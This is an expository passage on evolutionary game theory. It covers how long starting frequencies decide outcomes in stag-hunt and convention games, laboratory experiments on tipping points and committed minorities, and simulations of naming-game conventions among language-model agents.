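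Ellison (1993) concludes in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* that history largely determines play in a large population with random pairing, but that evolutionary forces may determine the outcome if people interact with only a few neighbours.

Suppose 20 hunters stand in a circle and each hunts with the two next to him. One hunter at a time revises by best response, with a 1% slip rate. A hunter with one hare-hunting neighbour does better with hare. After a single slip in an all-stag circle, the next relevant revision is by the hunter who slipped or by one of his two neighbours. If the hunter who slipped revises first, he goes back to stag. If either neighbour revises first, that neighbour switches to hare, and both then keep hunting hare because each has a hare-hunting neighbour.

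One slip therefore leads to a lasting pair two times in three, and the first lasting pair appears after about eight revisions per hunter. The pair then grows at both ends and covers the circle after roughly nine more revisions per hunter. When all 20 hunters meet one another instead, the same rule takes about 210,000 revisions per hunter to leave the state where everyone hunts stag. The wait on the circle doesn't grow with the population, because a larger circle has proportionally more places for a pair to form.

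**Mistakes that become more common as they spread.** Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, show that the wait can be short even when everybody meets everybody. They use the logit rule, under which costly mistakes are rarer. In the stag hunt, if a share y hunts hare, a reviser chooses hare with probability

f(y) = 1/(1 + e^(β(1 − 4y))),

where a larger β means less noise. In a very large population, dy/dt = f(y) − y. When noise is low, this equation has three rest points, one where nearly everyone hunts stag, one where nearly everyone hunts hare, and an unstable one between them. As noise rises, the first and the unstable one move together, merge and vanish. After that, every start leads to hare.

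In the stag hunt, the two rest points disappear when β falls to about 3.6, which corresponds to a 2.7% chance of choosing hare when everyone else hunts stag. At an error rate of 5%, a population that starts with everyone hunting stag has half its members hunting hare after fewer than five revisions each, whatever its size. Below 2.7%, the time this takes grows exponentially with population size. Kreindler and Young find that above an error rate of about 12%, the time has an upper limit that doesn't depend on population size in every two-strategy coordination game with a risk-dominant strategy.

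How long the starting frequencies matter depends on how hunters make mistakes. If they make mistakes at a constant rate whatever the payoffs, a large population leaves all stag quickly only if that rate is above 25%. Under the logit rule, mistakenly choosing hare loses a hunter less payoff as hare spreads, so these mistakes become more common.

*Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* (Kreindler and Young, 2012) gives a bound on adoption time for people who respond in this way to their neighbours. If the initial error rate is at least 5% and the gain from the new convention is at least 150%, a majority adopts it in under 80 revisions per person on average, whatever the network. The gain is the percentage by which the loss from deviating alone is larger under the new convention than under the old one. In the stag hunt, a lone deviator loses 3 from all hare and 1 from all stag, so the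 gain from moving to hare is (3 − 1)/1, or 200%, which meets the 150% condition. *The speed of innovation diffusion in social networks* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2020) gives a bound that doesn't depend on the network's structure and also covers directed networks, in which one person may respond to another but not the reverse.

Arieli and Young's *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games* lists best response to small random samples as another way the wait can be short. Suppose each reviser looks at two randomly chosen hunters, then hunts stag if both do and hare otherwise. If a share x hunts stag, the chance of choosing stag is x², which is less than x whenever some hunt stag and others hunt hare. In a large population, stag hunting then falls from 99% to 1% in about nine revisions per hunter, even if nobody makes mistakes. The starting frequencies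 matter here only if everyone starts out hunting stag.

For a firm prediction, a population must leave a majority slowly as well as reach it quickly. Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof look for conditions under which both are true of a set of states. In the stag hunt on the circle, the population reaches hare quickly and leaves it slowly, since a hunter returns to stag only if both neighbours hunt stag.

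### What makes the start matter for ever

All these waiting times assume a constant population size and mutation rate. If the chance of leaving an outcome falls fast enough over time, the population may never leave it, even though mutation never stops.

Sandholm and Pauzner (1997), in *Evolution, Population Growth, and History Dependence*, let the population grow while its members use best response and slip at a constant rate. With N hunters and a slip rate of 1%, the chance per round of leaving all stag shrinks roughly like 0.55ᴺ. The population goes on leaving all stag if these chances add up to infinity over time, and may stay for good if their sum is finite. The sum is finite when N grows faster than about 1.68 ln t, where t is the number of rounds. For leaving all hare, the corresponding rate is 0.35 ln t. There are three cases:

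- If N grows without limit but more slowly than 0.35 ln t, the population keeps switching between the two outcomes, but under mild conditions its chance of being at all hare approaches one.
- With growth between the two rates, it ends up at all hare for good.
- With growth faster than 1.68 ln t, it ends up at one outcome for good, and either one is possible.

These rates are very slow. A population growing at 1.68 ln t would have 23 hunters after a million rounds and 35 after a billion. Almost any real growth is faster, so Sandholm and Pauzner expect history to matter wherever populations grow. They also prove that if the population grows at least in proportion to ln t, the chance that it never leaves its starting basin approaches one as the slip rate goes to zero.

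The result depends on who meets whom. Sandholm and Pauzner think population growth would probably not protect a convention if each person kept a fixed number of neighbours, because the number of mistakes needed to overturn it locally would stay the same.

A falling mutation rate has the same effect as growth. With 20 hunters, the chance of leaving all stag is proportional to the fifth power of the mutation rate. If the mutation rate falls faster than t^(−1/5), the sum of these chances over time is finite, and the population may stay at all stag forever.

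Reinforcement can also make the start matter permanently. Benaïm, Schreiber and Tarrès (2004), in *Generalized Urn Models of Evolutionary Processes*, model a growing population as an urn with one colour of ball for each strategy, where each interaction adds or removes balls. Each update moves the frequencies by an amount inversely proportional to the population size, so the steps shrink as the population grows. Benaïm and colleagues prove that the population grows and converges with positive probability to any attractor that the process can reach and at which growth is expected. This also holds with mutation, provided that the deterministic equation with mutation still has that attractor. *Convergence of generalized urn models to non-equilibrium attractors* (2014) explains that the population tends to grow near such an attractor, and that a larger population follows the deterministic path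 more closely, so it stays near the attractor and grows further.

For example, suppose hunters never revise, and each newcomer chooses the best response to the current population but errs 1% of the time. To bring a population of 100 from 99% stag down to the threshold, 32 newcomers in a row would have to choose hare by mistake. In a population of 1,000, it would take 320.

Learning can produce the same shrinking steps without growth. Benaïm and Weibull point out that in fictitious play, each round changes the average of past moves less than the previous round did. In their models, every revision moves the frequencies by 1/N however long the process runs, so escape remains possible.

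### Comparing the wait with the period

To decide whether the start matters in practice, compare the waiting time with the period that the model is meant to describe.

1. Find the outcomes of the model without mutation, and calculate the average time W that the population takes to leave each one at the actual population size and mutation rate. Under best response with simultaneous revision, W is one divided by the chance of enough slips in a round. For other finite models, solve the linear equations for expected waiting times.
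2. Express W and the period T in the same unit, preferably revisions per person. One update in a population of 1,000 is only a thousandth of a revision per person.
3. If T is less than 1% of the shortest W, at most about 1% of populations will have left their first outcome, so treat the outcomes as permanent and use the basins or fixation probabilities. If T is more than five times the W of an outcome, fewer than 1% of populations that began there will still be in their first stay. In between, the share is about e^(−T/W).
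4. Repeat the calculation for the whole plausible range of mutation rates, since W can change enormously. For the 20 best-responding hunters and a period of 10,000 rounds, the start decides the outcome at a slip rate of 0.1%, and still does in almost 99% of populations at 1%. At 5%, nearly every population that starts at all stag will have left.
5. Check whether the population grows, whether the mutation rate or the size of the learning steps falls over time, and whether people respond to everyone or only to a few. Any of these can change the answer more than the payoffs do.

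If the period has no fixed end, one can use Lindner and Hellmann's method, described earlier, which stops the process with the same small probability in each round. If the process runs for H rounds on average, a population that starts at all stag has probability W/(W + H) of still being in its first stay there when the process stops. At a slip rate of 1%, this probability is 98.6% for an average of 10,000 rounds and 0.7% for an average of 100 million.

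Sandholm and Pauzner offer a rule of thumb that needs no calculation. If the mutation rate is low and the period is at most exponentially long in the population size, the starting frequencies should decide the outcome. The rule assumes that everyone responds to the whole population. It would give the wrong answer for the 20 hunters on the circle, where an all-stag start stops mattering after fewer than 20 revisions per hunter.

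## Testing for dependence on the start in experiments

The calculations so far assume a rule for how people revise their choices. Experiments can test whether outcomes in real groups depend on where the groups start, because the experimenter sets the payoffs, observes several groups playing the same game, and can sometimes choose each group's starting frequencies.

### Groups that differ by chance, by habit or by game

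Suppose ten groups of 20 people play the stag hunt, and some end up all hunting stag and the rest all hunting hare. The game then has more than one outcome, but the groups' starting frequencies may not explain why they ended up differently. Under the copying rule used earlier, a group that starts with 15 stag hunters has a 46% chance of ending up all hunting stag, so ten groups that all started with 15 would probably split as well.

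The evidence is stronger if the groups with more stag hunters in the first round are the ones that end up hunting stag. But the first round and the outcome could have a common cause. Cautious people may hunt hare in the first round and keep hunting hare whatever the others do, so the first round would predict the outcome without affecting it. To rule this out, the experimenter has to randomly assign groups different starting frequencies and find that the outcomes change with them.

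Outcomes can also differ because the games differ. Crawford's (2015) lecture slides, *Overview of Behavioral Game Theory*, review experiments in which people repeatedly chose one of seven effort levels, and their pay depended on their own effort and on the median or minimum effort. People made similar first choices in all five main versions, so those choices can't explain why the versions had very different outcomes. When two people stayed together throughout, 12 of 14 pairs reached the best outcome, but there was no trend towards it when partners changed every round.

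### The continental divide game

*Adaptive behavior and coordination failure* (Van Huyck, Cook and Battalio, 1997) gives the clearest case of first choices predicting the outcome. The experiment had ten groups of seven people. In each of 15 rounds, everyone chose a number from 1 to 14 without seeing the others' choices, then learned the group's median. Each person's pay depended on their own number and the median. The table shows some of the payoffs in cents.

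| Own choice | Median 3 | Median 7 | Median 8 | Median 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 72 | 1 | −48 |
| 5 | 52 | 83 | 46 | 15 |
| 7 | 28 | 78 | 75 | 63 |
| 8 | 11 | 69 | 83 | 80 |
| 10 | −37 | 40 | 89 | 104 |
| 12 | −100 | −5 | 78 | 112 |

If the median is 7, the best reply is 5. If everyone then plays 5, the best reply is 4, and after that 3, which is the best reply to itself. If the median is 8, successive best replies are 10, 11 and 12, and 12 is also the best reply to itself. The game has two stable outcomes, 3 and 12, with a basin boundary between 7 and 8. Each person earns $1.12 per round at 12 but only 60 cents at 3.

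All five groups with a first median of 7 or below moved towards 3, and the other five, with a first median of 8 or above, all moved towards 12. If the first median were unrelated to the outcome, five low and five high outcomes would have a 1 in 252 chance of matching the first medians this perfectly.

If three people in a group of seven open with 7 or less and three open with 8 or more, the seventh person's first choice determines which side of the boundary the median falls on. Van Huyck and colleagues describe the low outcomes as coordination failure that grew from small historical accidents.

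Nobody assigned the groups their starts, so a common cause of both start and outcome remains possible. But a slight difference in people's taste for high or low numbers could hardly explain why groups that began close together ended nine numbers apart, each in the direction that the payoffs favour. The experiment is much less useful for identifying how people learn because, as Crawford points out, almost any rule by which people move towards higher payoffs, given the latest median, predicts the same result.

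### Changing the payoffs without moving the threshold

The payoffs in a stag hunt determine both the threshold share of stag hunters and how much people lose by choosing the action that earns less at the current share. *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games* (Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck, 2001) compared three stag hunts with the same threshold, 80%, but different losses.

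| Stag against stag | Stag against hare | Hare against stag | Hare against hare | Stag's advantage when a share x hunts stag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | 35 | 40 | 50(x − 0.8) |
| 45 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 25(x − 0.8) |
| 45 | 0 | 42 | 12 | 15(x − 0.8) |

When 60% of players hunt stag, a stag hunter earns 10 less than a hare hunter in the first game, 5 less in the second and 3 less in the third. All three games have the same basins of attraction under both the replicator equation and best response. But in the experiment, hare hunting became more common in the games where this difference in earnings was larger.

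The fixation formula gives the same pattern because larger payoff differences act like stronger selection. In the earlier example with 12 stag hunters among 20, stronger selection cut the chance that everyone ends up hunting stag from 41% to 7%. Two experiments with the same threshold can therefore find different outcomes from the same starting frequencies.

Another difference between the three games might explain the result. Hare is nearly riskless in the first game, where it pays 35 or 40, but in the third it pays 12 or 42. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* compares three stag hunts designed to separate the two effects. Making hare relatively safer while keeping the same incentive to choose the better strategy sharply increased hare hunting. Increasing that incentive while holding relative riskiness constant had no effect on how often people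 chose each strategy. The groups in the first game may therefore have moved towards hare more because it was safe than because of the size of the loss.

What people learned in earlier games matters too. Crawford reports that groups that repeat an identical stag hunt strongly favour hare. But when Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio slightly changed the payoffs and action labels every round, all seven of their groups reached all stag or seemed to be heading there.

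### Overturning a convention with a committed minority

Another way to test how strongly an outcome attracts a group is to let the group settle and then disturb it. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In every round, the program paired people at random, showed each pair the same picture of a face and asked both to type a name for it. Each earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. People saw only their partner's answer and did not know how large the group was.

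Every group soon agreed on a name. Then the experimenters' confederates, whom the other players could not identify, all switched to the same new name and kept using it. Confederates made up less than 25% of the players in five groups and between 25% and 31% in the other five.

- In the five groups with the smaller minorities, the largest of which was 21%, on average only 6% of the ordinary players were using the new name in the final round.
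- In all five groups with minorities of 25% or more, most ordinary players adopted the new name. At 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% of them did, and at 31% everyone did.

In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

When both names have equal payoffs, the expected threshold is one half. Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change* gives the figure from classical stability analysis as 51%. The committed minority succeeds with a smaller share because its members never revise their choice, while ordinary players judge by a limited number of recent encounters.

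Centola and colleagues model this with players who remember the last 12 names they heard and use the most common one. Let C be the committed share and p the share of all choices that use the new name. An ordinary player then picks the new name with probability f(p), the chance that it makes up most of 12 random draws, with a coin toss for ties. In a large group, the shares settle where

p = C + (1 − C) f(p).

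When C is small, this equation has a solution at which nearly all ordinary players keep the old name. As C rises, that solution moves towards an unstable one, and the two merge and disappear when C reaches about 24.2%. At that point, about 10% of the ordinary players are using the new name. Any larger minority switches the whole group to the new name. Centola and colleagues found the same 24.2% threshold in simulations of 1,000 players.

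The threshold depends on how many names players remember. The same equation gives a threshold of 11% when they remember four, and the simulations give about 40% when they remember 100. The threshold also depends on payoffs. A minority below 10% is enough if players value the new name twice as much as the old one.

A committed minority changes the process itself, not just the starting frequencies, because some members follow a fixed rule. The model of Centola and colleagues has only one absorbing state, in which everyone uses the minority's name, however small the minority is. The old name therefore cannot last forever, although it can last a very long time if the minority is small. The experiment does show that an established convention withstands a committed minority of one size and gives way to a slightly larger one, as one would expect near a basin boundary. Showing that the new name is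 also self-sustaining would require withdrawing the confederates and seeing whether the group keeps it.

### A norm that people stop liking

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021, *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments*) used no confederates. They formed 54 groups from 1,020 students, nearly all of 20, and had randomly matched pairs choose between blue and green. At first everyone earned more from blue, and every group settled on it. Each person's preference then switched to green at a random time, and eventually everyone would have been better off if the whole group had chosen green.

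A pair that failed to match paid a penalty, which was larger the more people in the group chose the other colour. Let b be the gain from choosing one's preferred colour, P the maximum penalty and q the share choosing green. If the penalty is proportional to the share choosing the other colour, green costs P(1 − q)² on average and blue costs Pq². Green is then the better choice when b exceeds P(1 − 2q), so the tipping threshold is

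q = 0.5 − 0.5 b/P.

Some people may switch earlier because they believe their example will speed up the change. Andreoni and colleagues assume that a person who expects to bring the change forward by γ rounds switches at 0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ)b/P. Their model predicted that groups would change if the tipping threshold was below 35% and stay with blue if it was much higher.

| Condition | Tipping threshold | Groups that changed to green |
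|---|---|---|
| Small penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Large gain | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Participants set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |

The prediction was right for 23 of these 24 groups. According to the formula, the baseline is so much worse because, with a threshold of 43%, only someone who expects to bring the change forward by about six rounds would go first. Given the distribution of γ that Andreoni and colleagues estimated, about 1% of people would do so, compared with more than half when the threshold is 30%.

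The baseline groups kept a colour that nobody preferred any longer, presumably because they had started with it. The experiment can't show this directly, because no group started with green under the final preferences for comparison.

### How well the thresholds match

| Experiment | Predicted boundary | Where the groups divided |
|---|---|---|
| Van Huyck and colleagues | a first median between 7 and 8 | between 7 and 8 |
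| Centola and colleagues | a committed minority of about 24% | between 21% and 25% |
| Andreoni and colleagues | a tipping threshold of about 35% | between 30% and 43% |

The predictions agree well with the results in all three experiments, but the tests were not equally demanding. Van Huyck and colleagues could read their boundary off the payoff table without estimating anything. Centola and colleagues had to estimate the memory length, first from earlier experiments on the same website and then from the new data. Their model correctly predicts about 80% of individual choices, but this is a weaker test than predicting the tipping point, because most people in a settled group repeat the usual name.

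Andreoni and colleagues estimated the spread of γ from their own data. They also fitted the model to half the conditions and successfully predicted the others. No condition with a fixed penalty fell between 30% and 43%, so any cutoff in that range would have separated those groups equally well. The model also predicts the right outcome for every group in the naming experiment.

### Populations of language-model agents

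A language model is a program trained to continue text. Experimenters can run many copies of one as agents that play a game, and can easily set the starting frequencies by writing each agent's memory before play begins.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) adapted the naming game to groups of LLM agents, usually 24 per group. The agents in each pair each chose a letter, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 otherwise. Each agent could see its last five encounters. Groups that started with empty memories settled on a shared letter with all four models tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama).

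When agents had only two letters to choose from, one letter usually won more often, although single agents with no memory showed no preference. In one model the bias first appeared at the third encounter, when agents reacted differently to mirror-image histories. The complete state of this population consists of the agents' memories, so an analyst who knew only their first choices would have missed the bias.

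Ashery and colleagues then started populations in full agreement on one letter or the other. With most models, the population kept its starting letter until a committed minority was large enough to overturn it. Overturning the favoured letter took a larger minority than overturning the other. The required share ranged from 2% with one model (a single agent in a population of 48) to 67% with another. Populations of Llama 3.1 agents that started on the less favoured letter switched to the other with no committed agents. Whether the outcome of this game depends on the start therefore varies with the model playing it.

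These thresholds depend on a time limit. For most models, a minority counted as large enough only if it won within 30 rounds, so a smaller one might succeed later.

*Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), which places agents on networks, suggests that different groups don't always settle in the same way. Half the runs were down to three or fewer conventions within about 200 rounds, but only a minority reached a single convention within 400. Local agreement may have let different conventions persist, as in the two villages described earlier.

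*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports a preregistered test in which a control pulled 20 agents towards a target while a reward pulled them towards a different point. The agents clustered tightly in all 72 runs. They settled on the target when the control was strong enough and near the reward's peak when the reward was much stronger. At the boundary between the two, either outcome could occur. Different outcomes under the same settings show bistability, but testing whether the agents' starting goals decide the outcome would require varying those goals.

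Simulations with language models are not evidence of how people behave. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) warns that such simulations of society are still unreliable because the agents are inconsistent and biased. For the same reason, a threshold measured with one model may not hold for another.

### Few groups, short play and starts that nobody assigned

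People in the same group influence one another, so each group counts as one observation, and the 70 people in the continental divide experiment provide only ten. Ten successes in ten groups are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as low as 74%. If an experimenter assigns three groups to each of two starts, a perfect separation has a 5% probability under chance. With four groups per start, this falls to 1.4%. With five groups per start, the probability is 2.4% if there is one exception and 10% if there is one on each side.

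Experiments are also short compared with the waiting times discussed in the previous section. The naming groups played about 45 rounds on average. If a convention lasted 1,000 rounds on average before chance overturned it, the probability of seeing it fall within 45 rounds would be about 4%, and the probability of seeing this in at least one of five such groups would be about 20%. A run without any change is therefore weak evidence that a convention is permanent. Short play also makes thresholds harder to locate. In the simulations of Centola and colleagues, a minority between 25% and 30% often has not converted the whole population after 45 rounds, though it eventually would.

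The hardest problem is that a group's first choices reflect what its members expect of one another. Andreoni and colleagues kept the threshold at 43%, at which none of the baseline groups had changed, and altered only what people knew. When a poll let members state which colour they preferred, five of six groups changed. When the instructions described how preferences had developed in other groups, four of six did. All these groups began by coordinating on blue, so a record of their starting colours alone would not distinguish groups with very different prospects.

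One remedy is to create the expectations on purpose. In *Focal Points and Bargaining*, Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993) conditioned participants in different treatments to use one of four solutions to a bargaining game, then observed whether the conditioning lasted over an extended period of play.

The stag hunt would allow a similar test. Half the groups, chosen at random, could earn a bonus for hunting stag in the first ten rounds, and the other half a bonus for hunting hare. After the bonuses end, all the groups face the same payoffs. If the two halves keep hunting stag at different rates, the difference must come from their starts.
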